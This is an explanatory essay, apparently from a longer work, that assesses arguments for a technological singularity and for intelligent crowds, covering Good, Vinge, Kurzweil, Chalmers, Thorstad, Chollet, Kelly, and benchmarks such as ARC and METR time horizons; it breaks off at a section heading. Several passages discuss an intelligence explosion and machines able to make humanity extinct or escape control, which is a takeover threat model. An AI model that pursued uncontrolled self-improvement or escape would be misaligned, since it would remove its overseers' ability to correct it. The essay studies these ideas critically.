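# Arguments against the singularity and against the idea that crowds and networks are intelligent

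## What is claimed about a singularity, and about intelligent crowds and networks?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which AI systems that improve themselves become far more intelligent than people, fast enough to break the continuity of human history. Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems together. Some writers use the phrase for a much stronger claim, that crowds, companies or the whole internet think much as a person does. Both ideas credit intelligence to something other than a single human being. The idea of a singularity grew out of the early computing of the 1950s and 1960s, while the idea of intelligent groups is older and has roots in nineteenth-century comparisons of society to a living body.

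### Good's argument and what later writers made of it

The British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, made the argument several times. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could set a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow, with all the problems of science and technology passing to machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched how this might happen. Engineers would first build a machine with the inborn intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would cost many times as much, and one equal to the baby Newton only a little more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good allowed that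 machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it "odds on" that it had none, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Good argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

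If Good is right, a better designer can produce a better design, but his argument doesn't establish how much better it will be or how long the work will take. Suppose the first machine improves on its maker by 10 per cent, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that built it, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first maker. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink this quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the research institute MIRI (2007), compared an intelligence explosion to nuclear fission, saying that the process runs away if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

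The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the name "singularity" to a 1983 opinion article by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. The word had already been used in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, in which John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essential feature was superhuman intellect, and the singularity was the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that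 ran such experiments faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and people. Vinge expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030.

*The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), popularized the idea and changed it. Kurzweil's singularity is a future period, before the middle of this century, in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Self-improving AI contributes to this change, but the main cause is the acceleration of technology as a whole. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce about twenty thousand years' worth of progress at the rate of 2000. People would merge with their machines, so no one would be left behind except by choice.

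The word "singularity" covers several different claims, and Yudkowsky complained that people mash them together. His MIRI post sorts them into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon beyond which prediction fails (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good). The strong versions of these claims conflict, though the modest versions support one another. For example, extending today's curve for computing power smoothly to 2099 means making a prediction about a world that Vinge thought unpredictable. It also assumes that smarter designers would not steepen the curve, whereas Good thought they would.

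Chalmers takes Good's version as the core sense and puts it into premises:

1. Before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. He also keeps the timing loose on purpose, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. That caution looks wise beside bolder forecasts. Besides the guess of 1978, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 but later disowned the estimate. These missed dates do little to weaken the argument itself, which concerns what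 happens once machines of a certain ability exist.

Chalmers also measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so the conclusion doesn't require machines to be conscious. A system whose outputs were superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it felt anything. The argument does require intelligence to be comparable across different systems, an assumption Chalmers states openly and then tries to do without.

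### A quantity, its growth, and a break in history

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) follows an earlier scheme by Amnon Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis claims that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. In the version that descends from Good, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows through recursive self-improvement, as AI helps to build better AI, which in turn helps to build still better AI. The term "intelligence explosion" refers only to this rapid, self-reinforcing growth, while the singularity hypothesis also claims that the growth will last long enough to cause the discontinuity.

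Most of the argument depends on the shape of the growth. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so that the quantity would become infinite at a finite date. In the table, each kind of growth starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years.

| Years elapsed | Linear (adds 0.5 a year) | Exponential (doubles every two years) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
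|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 2.95 | 3.86 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic column comes from an example of Yudkowsky's that Chalmers quotes. In it, computing speed doubles for every two years of work by chip designers, and the designers are themselves computers. After the first doubling they do two years' work in one year, after the second in six months, then in three months, and so on. The infinite series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to four years. A smooth curve through these points has the formula L = 4/(4 − t), where L is the level and t is the number of years elapsed. Its growth rate is L/4, which is 25 per cent a year at level 1, 100 per cent at level 4 and 1,000 per cent at level 40. The exponential curve's growth rate is about 35 per cent a year at every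 level.

During the first two years the hyperbolic process is, if anything, the slowest of the three. Someone with only the early data would struggle to tell which process they were observing. Kurzweil makes a similar point about exponential growth with a parable. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than one per cent of a lake when its owner goes on holiday. Seven doublings later they have increased 128-fold, covered the lake and killed the fish.

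Yudkowsky's example describes what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, in which thinking gets faster but not necessarily better. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand dog years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Chalmers therefore combines speed with intelligence. If each generation is twice as fast as the last and also 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out literal infinity, and Kurzweil likewise says that growth rates will stay finite and will only seem to tear history apart. Defenders need the physical limits to be far above the human level, and Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near them.

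The word "accelerating" is ambiguous. When a quantity rises from 1 to 2 to 4, its growth speeds up in units but stays constant in percentage terms, so exponential growth counts as accelerating only in the first sense. Exponential growth may also be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years would take twenty. For this reason, most models of an intelligence explosion are hyperbolic. In the one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18.

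The growth also has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to its history, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and the world has somewhat more than eight billion people. Birth rates fell, and in 2019 United Nations forecasters expected the total to level off near 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that the burden of proof is on defenders of the singularity, who must show that rapid growth would continue while intelligence rises through many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Thorstad thinks they have not shown this.

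How far AI must surpass humans to produce a singularity depends on what counts as a break in history. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who defend the hypothesis, require at least two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Chalmers uses the distance in intelligence between a mouse and a genius. Defenders picture either a future in which people live on as digital copies of themselves or one in which machines can make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will. If AI only matched good engineers, or doubled the speed of research for a decade and then levelled off, that would be an enormous event, but the singularity hypothesis would still be false.

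### From the thinking Earth to the wisdom of crowds

The best-known early statement of the claim that crowds and networks are intelligent is *The Formation of the Noosphere*, an essay by the Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin that Vidal (2021) dates to 1947. Teilhard argued that humanity was growing a new planetary layer above the biosphere, "an envelope of thinking substance", which he named the noosphere after the Greek word for mind. He reasoned that other families of animals branch and drift apart, but humans can reflect on their own thoughts and share them, so their branches fold back towards one another. In his account, schools and libraries then do for the species what chromosomes do for an animal, machines link up into a single mechanism around the globe, and people together make up a "Brain of brains".

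Teilhard saw an obvious difficulty in the comparison, since thought in an ordinary brain arises from nerve fibres that do not think, whereas every member of the collective brain already thinks. He still judged the resemblances too many and too strong to be superficial. His argument rests mostly on analogy, which is weak support because trade can resemble the circulation of blood without being the blood of any animal.

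In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a historical review from 2011, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen describes the global brain as a metaphor for the intelligent network that people form together with their knowledge and communication technologies. He finds three traditions behind the idea. Organicists treat society or the planet as a living system. Encyclopedists, such as the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet and the novelist H. G. Wells, want a universal store of knowledge. Emergentists expect evolution to produce a new level above the individual.

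Some descriptions are much more than metaphors. P2P Foundation's *Global Brain* reproduces a definition from the Principia Cybernetica Project, an online effort to build a philosophy from the theory of evolving systems. By this definition, the network of people and computers already makes decisions, solves problems and discovers new ideas. It serves as humanity's nervous system, no one controls it, and its "thought" is spread across all its parts.

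In 2004 the journalist James Surowiecki brought a far more modest idea to general readers in *The Wisdom of Crowds*. He claimed that under the right conditions the combined judgement of many people beats that of most individuals among them, including experts. For example, if five people guess that a jar of 100 beans holds 70, 90, 100, 120 and 130, their average is 102, which is closer than four of the five guesses. The average is accurate because the high and low guesses largely cancel out, which doesn't require the five people to form a mind.

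So the phrase "collective intelligence" covers claims of very different strength.

- **Accuracy.** A group's combined answers are often closer to the truth than most of its members' answers. The evidence is a comparison of guesses with facts.
- **General ability.** Some groups are better than others across many kinds of task, as some individuals are. Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed in 2010 that a single statistical factor, the c factor, captures this, on the model of the factor g that psychologists extract from individual intelligence tests. The evidence is a pattern of correlations between groups' scores on different tasks.
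- **Mind or personhood.** A crowd, company or network literally thinks, has experiences, or deserves the standing of a person. These are separate claims in their turn, since an organisation might hold beliefs and goals without feeling anything, and the law already treats companies as persons for some purposes without anyone asking whether they are conscious.

Teilhard believes in a collective mind, Surowiecki defends the accuracy of crowds, and the Principia Cybernetica definition moves between the two claims in a single paragraph. An argument for or against one claim on this scale does not easily carry over to another. If people in a crowd copy one another and badly misjudge house prices, that weakens the claim that crowds are accurate on such questions, but not the claim that a well-run firm can hold beliefs. If the c factor turned out to be a statistical artefact, the average of the bean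 guesses would still be 102. A proof that no network could ever be conscious would not make prediction markets less accurate. Likewise, many accurate averages would not show that a crowd has a mind.

### Why the two claims meet

Claims about the singularity and about intelligent networks were linked from the start. Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive, and one was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Vinge wrote that the internet might bring on the singularity before anything else did, and that the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of discussion boards, was already keeping the world's computers running. Good expected intelligent machines to exchange information far faster than a human committee can by talking. If the links between them were close enough, whether to count one machine or several would be "a matter of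 definition". Ray Solomonoff, another pioneer of AI, described a rapidly growing crowd of artificial researchers as well as an explosion in speed.

Critics have drawn opposite conclusions from the overlap between the singularity and collective intelligence. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, treats the two as one outlook. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) calls it "cybernetic totalism", the belief that people and reality are ultimately nothing but information patterns, and describes the singularity as its most dramatic article of faith. A decade later, *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human* extended the criticism to the global brain and the "digital hive". Others accept one claim and doubt the other. Thorstad's survey lists Heylighen, a leading theorist of the global brain, among the critics of the singularity. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*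 magazine and an enthusiast for networked intelligence, is also a sceptic. If intelligence belongs to whole societies, a lone machine improving itself in a laboratory seems much less likely to outrun everybody else. But this argument requires taking collective intelligence seriously, which Lanier would consider part of the mistake. Another reply, already implicit in Good and Solomonoff, is that machines can form societies too.

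As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so machines now do part of the work they do in Good's argument. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that the major laboratories are investing heavily in systems that revise their own prompts, tools and even parameters, but that in most attempts to let such systems improve themselves unaided, the gains have levelled off quickly. Researchers can now measure whether each improvement makes the next one easier, which Good could only reason about.

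## Is intelligence a single quantity that could explode?

The growth curves used to argue for a singularity all plot a level of intelligence against time. In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, and Kevin Kelly each published an essay arguing that no such level exists. Chollet held that intelligence is always fitted to a particular situation, and Kelly that it has many dimensions, so nobody can rank minds on a single scale. If either is right, a forecast that machines will become a thousand times more intelligent than people has no clear meaning.

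### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argues that a mind solves problems only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. He also argues that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it comes with built-in expectations of hands, a sucking mouth and eyes on a movable head. He cites children who grow up in the wild and never acquire language. He adds that if the brain mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would be solving impossible problems and taking over the world, but they aren't. Yudkowsky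 quotes the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, from December 2017.

Yudkowsky tests these arguments by asking whether they would also have ruled out humans. A chimpanzee's mind depends on its body and surroundings too, and no chimpanzee genius has built a rocket, yet people went to the Moon. He argues that the range of human ability is a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains, including Einstein's, have nearly the same size and design. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days without studying human games, and surpassed everything people had learned about it over the centuries. He grants that a mind needs some experience of its situation, but says it doesn't follow that it needs decades.

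The comparison with chimpanzees is a good answer to anyone who calls superhuman intelligence impossible. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence about how quickly machine intelligence could improve. Go has exact rules, so a computer can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won, but it can't train this way in medicine or politics.

Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. It states that if every possible problem counts equally, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average, and none beats random guessing. For example, suppose someone has to predict the third toss of a coin from the first two. Whatever the first two tosses are, the third can be heads or tails, so every prediction rule is right in exactly four of the eight possible sequences. Chollet concluded that an intelligence can only be good at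 specific problems.

But the theorem depends on the equal weighting. As Yudkowsky observes, if all sequences are equally likely, a thousand heads in a row are no guide to the next toss, and the real world isn't like that. Suppose instead that each coin has a fixed bias, unknown to the guesser, and that every bias from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Runs of the same result are then more common. The rule "predict whatever came last" is right two times in three and "predict the opposite" one time in three, although neither rule contains any information about a particular coin.

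Yudkowsky uses coins to put methods in a rough order of generality. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent suits only coins with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. This estimate starts at one half, rises to five in six after four straight heads, and in time approaches the coin's true bias, whatever it is, as long as it is fixed. A person will also notice that heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails repeats, which Laplace's rule misses. Solomonoff induction is more general still. It is an ideal procedure that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with short programs, though no real computer could run it. Each method works in more of the environments that our world tends to contain than the one before.

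Chollet later accepted much of this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) grants that the tasks that matter in our universe are not spread evenly over all possible problems, and sees no reason in principle why human efficiency at learning should be an upper limit. He still argues that human intelligence is general only over a certain range, and compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a set of athletic tests would yield a single factor for overall fitness, much as intelligence tests yield the factor g. But no amount of fitness would equip a person for the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer can follow. On this account, an AI could surpass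 people by learning more efficiently within the human range or by covering a wider one. This is a much weaker claim than that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

### Many dimensions and no ladder

The coins don't address Kelly's objection, which is about how to compare one mind with another. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium, Kelly invites readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. No one has a measurement that could rank them. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other respects. Kelly thinks the ladder of intelligence comes from the old ladder of evolution, which put people at the top even though every species alive today has an equally long line of ancestors. He sees a mind as a bundle of abilities that vary separately,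 and a designer who improves one has to give up something in another. Machines as a class outdo people at physical tasks, but no single machine outdoes an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expects the same of AI. He foresees many strange new kinds of mind with no overall winner, something like the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian explosion half a billion years ago, rather than an explosion upwards.

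Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but "smarter than humans" can still be meaningful. A mind that did better than another on every dimension would be smarter however anyone chose to weigh them. The comparison lacks an answer only when each mind does better on some dimensions. The argument from trade-offs also assumes fixed resources. When designs improve or computing power grows, many abilities can rise together. A present-day phone, for example, takes better pictures, calculates faster and stores more than three separate machines did thirty years ago. Whether one AI system will outdo people at nearly everything is an empirical question that can't be settled by counting dimensions.

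For now, AI's abilities are uneven, as Kelly would expect. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that reducing general intelligence to a single linear quantity requires arbitrary choices. It predicts that AI will keep combining superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same area.

Chalmers replied to this kind of objection seven years before Kelly wrote. His argument starts with any capacity, G, that helps a system create other systems with G. More G must raise that ability at least in proportion. If people can build a system with more G than they have, that system can build one with more still, and so on. The argument also needs an ability people care about, H, that rises when G has risen far enough. G could be something narrower than general intelligence, such as skill at AI research, and H could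 be skill at designing medicines or weapons.

This largely refutes the idea that an explosion requires one general intelligence. It leaves open whether any real capacity has the special property, and whether H rises with G. For example, an AI might get steadily better at writing the code that trains AI but no better at medicine. The phrase "in proportion" also requires a scale on which "10 per cent more" has a meaning. IQ is not such a scale. Testers fix the average at 100 by convention and derive the other scores from people's rank in the population, so someone who scores 150 is not 50 per cent more intelligent than someone who scores 100.

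### Two attempts to define a scale

The most ambitious proposal is a single scale for all possible agents. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version an agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards from its environment, which could be a game, a maze or a market. The agent's universal intelligence is

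Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and that keeps total reward to 1 or less. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.

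The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. Because simple environments count for more, an agent that looks for simple patterns first will tend to score well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

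No one can use the formula as it stands, because no general method exists for computing K. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on approximations and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The weights also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language alters every K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

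Universal intelligence can't grow without limit, because the weights on this scale add up to no more than 1 and so no agent can score above 1. But this limit doesn't rule out an explosion, which may raise the score only slightly. An environment with a 40-bit program has a weight of less than one trillionth, so an agent that went from helpless to perfect in it would hardly change its score. If that environment resembled our world, the agent's improvement could still be the most important event in history.

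Chollet rejects the search for one absolute scale of intelligence and proposes measuring AI against people, over the range of tasks people can do. He argues that developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data. With unlimited data, even a program that just looks up the most similar past situation will master a video game. OpenAI Five, an AI that played the game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than a hundred.

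Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over a stated range of tasks. His measure accounts for how much the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the new situations differ from the ones it practised on. If two people with the same background each play twenty hands of an unfamiliar card game, the one who ends up playing better has shown more intelligence, at least for games like that one.

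### Chollet's tests and forecasts in late 2026

Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet believes people are born with, about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry. AI systems did badly for several years, and sceptics could cite their scores as evidence that AI had skill without intelligence.

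That evidence no longer holds, because AI reasoning models now score close to the maximum on the original puzzles, according to *PotARCin* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in December 2026, and that four teams passed 85 per cent. The competition limits computing power and forbids internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, given four graphics processors and twelve hours, and attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than one breakthrough.

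ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, puts an agent in an unfamiliar game without telling it the rules or the goal. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on it, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, while the other harness preserved its internal reasoning between steps. On 96 per cent of the levels the model used fewer actions than the median human tester. OpenAI had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by changing two settings to preserve its reasoning and condense long histories, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

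If only practice within the game counts, AI has now overtaken most people on a test built to measure efficient learning. It may still fall short of Chollet's definition, which also takes prior knowledge into account. In 2019 he wrote that such a test should exclude systems with more prior knowledge than people are born with, and a large language model absorbs far more text in training than anyone could read. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compares costs and shows that systems with similar accuracy can also differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure a knack for one kind of puzzle. These are reasonable doubts about the high scores, but they apply just as much to the earlier low ones.

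Chollet's forecasts have held up less well than his definition. In 2017 he expected civilisation as a whole to develop superhuman AI over centuries. He called the pace of progress roughly linear and thought that better brains would make no real difference to it. In 2019 he described deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as good only for situations close to the training data, though he allowed that later methods might change this. Systems built on deep learning now solve puzzles he designed to be unlike anything they had seen, and a timescale of centuries is hard to defend. He also predicted that a superhuman AI would be no more able than a single person to build an AI greater than itself. Nobody has strictly tested that prediction yet, because people still direct the work at AI companies.

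### Hours, doublings and index points

An ARC score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it could never record an explosion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with no upper limit. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. The models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. This measures the difficulty of the task, and the AI may finish it much faster than a person would.

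The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Kelly complained in 2017 that he could find no evidence of AI doubling in power at regular intervals, but such evidence now exists for time horizons. Forecasters rely heavily on this measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

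The exact figures are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long a person would need for them. Early in 2026, the estimate of a leading model's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Measured progress also depends on which tasks are counted. The models did much worse where METR asked for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) looks at real work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the time horizons that forecasters infer from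 benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is only about eighteen months of progress. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so practical ability is falling further behind the benchmarks.

Suppose, though, that the measurements are exactly right and the trend continues from 27 hours. The table is an illustration and not a forecast.

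| Months elapsed | Time horizon (hours) | Hours gained since last row | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | – | 0 |
| 3.6 | 54 | 27 | 1 |
| 7.2 | 108 | 54 | 2 |
| 10.8 | 216 | 108 | 3 |
| 14.4 | 432 | 216 | 4 |
| 18 | 864 | 432 | 5 |

The growth is exponential when measured in hours, at about tenfold a year, with each step twice as big as the last. Plotting it in doublings instead gives a straight line, and both graphs accurately show the same models doing the same tasks.

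Hyperbolic growth would bend upwards on both graphs, including the one that counts doublings. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the time horizon would become infinite after 36 months. Even an infinite time horizon need not be a singularity. By definition, a model has one if its success rate never drops below one half, however long the task, and a system no better than a competent team of engineers might achieve that.

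A simple model of reliability helps explain this. In the model, a task is a chain of steps, and one mistake ruins it. A system that errs on 1 per cent of steps will finish a chain of 69 steps about half the time. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent, it will finish 138 steps about half the time, and with 0.1 per cent, 693 steps. Raising reliability per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent, a gain of less than one percentage point, therefore makes the time horizon ten times as long.

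Another widely used scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. It uses the kind of statistics examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each AI model gets an ability, each benchmark gets a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the gap between them. On a given benchmark, every ten-point gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If that factor is three, a model that starts at 50 per cent will reach 75 per cent after ten points, 90 after twenty and 96 after thirty. As the index rises steadily, the percentage rises by less and less, while the odds grow exponentially from 1 to 27.

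Any claim about acceleration depends on the scale used to measure progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment that Anthropic's progress on the Epoch index had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. That means about twice as many index points per month, and a different scale could give a different multiple. A single number can also hide differences between abilities, which were Kelly's concern. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several metrics and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to training because computers can check answers automatically, and Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

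Some older disagreements also depend on the choice of scale. Kelly once asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was growing exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponential effort adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly considered this almost the opposite of an explosion. It could be, but only if each level is a small step. If one level separates a mouse from a person, adding levels at a steady rate would be alarming. Chollet says that physics advanced about as far from 1950 to 2000 as in the fifty years before, and calls scientific progress linear, while Yudkowsky answers that world economic output has grown exponentially. Both can be right, because Chollet is counting discoveries and Yudkowsky is measuring economic output.

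So "explosive" means little without a scale and a reason for preferring it. Employers have a reason to count hours of skilled work, because those are what they pay for. The singularity hypothesis needs a scale tied to a break in history, such as the share of scientific research that AI can do without people, or how many years it takes to develop technologies that would once have taken a century. Neither the time horizon nor the Epoch index measures these directly.

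### What improves when AI improves itself?

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is similarly loose. In 1998 Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a system slightly better than people at solving problems in general, which would start the loop by designing a better AI. By 2017 he preferred to ask how the power of a thinking system grows with more resources and further work on its design, with self-improvement as just one factor. Chollet used the phrase much more broadly, to cover manufacturing robots that build better manufacturing robots, empires that gain soldiers as they grow and use them to expand further, and money that is used to make more money. In this sense civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years without exploding, and Chollet expected AI to be one more tool for doing so.

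MIRI replies that a definition this broad covers every process that feeds on its own results, including the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. Those processes differ enormously in speed, and speed is what matters. The reply is fair, but it also means that anyone who warns of an explosion has to show that this particular loop is fast, because fitting the definition doesn't establish that.

Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Every loop of improvement needs some signal to tell better from worse, and automating the loop means trusting that signal in place of a person's judgement. In programming and mathematics, a computer can provide the signal by checking the answer. Elsewhere, a closed loop may amplify whatever goes in until it turns into noise, like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. Using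 many AI agents together does not solve this if they are all copies with the same training, since they will tend to repeat the same ideas.

What counts as self-improvement depends on where the boundary of the self lies. On the narrowest view the self is the model, and it improves itself only if it changes its own parameters. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much this leaves out, because only the software around the model, its harness, differed. If an AI wrote a better harness for itself, most people would want to call that self-improvement. A wider boundary includes the whole company, with its staff, data and computing power, and a still wider one includes the chip makers and investors. Widening the boundary makes a self-improvement loop easier to find but also less surprising.

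The boundary determines which inputs count as outside help. If a company doubles its number of researchers and chips, and its models then improve twice as fast as the year before, its AI may have contributed a great deal or nothing. No one could tell which from the speed of improvement alone. Progress that kept speeding up while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same would be evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

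## Why might self-improving AI slow down instead of speeding up?

AI can help build better AI for a long time even as progress slows. Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis rests on this possibility. Many earlier critics denied that general intelligence is a coherent idea, or that machines will soon reach the human level. Thorstad accepts both ideas for the sake of argument and instead gives five reasons to doubt the predicted growth. The first is that such growth would be extraordinary, so the burden of proof lies with those who predict it. The other four are ways growth could slow: good ideas get harder to find, some steps can't be hurried, physics and resources set limits, and performance rises more slowly than computing power.

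### Good ideas get harder to find

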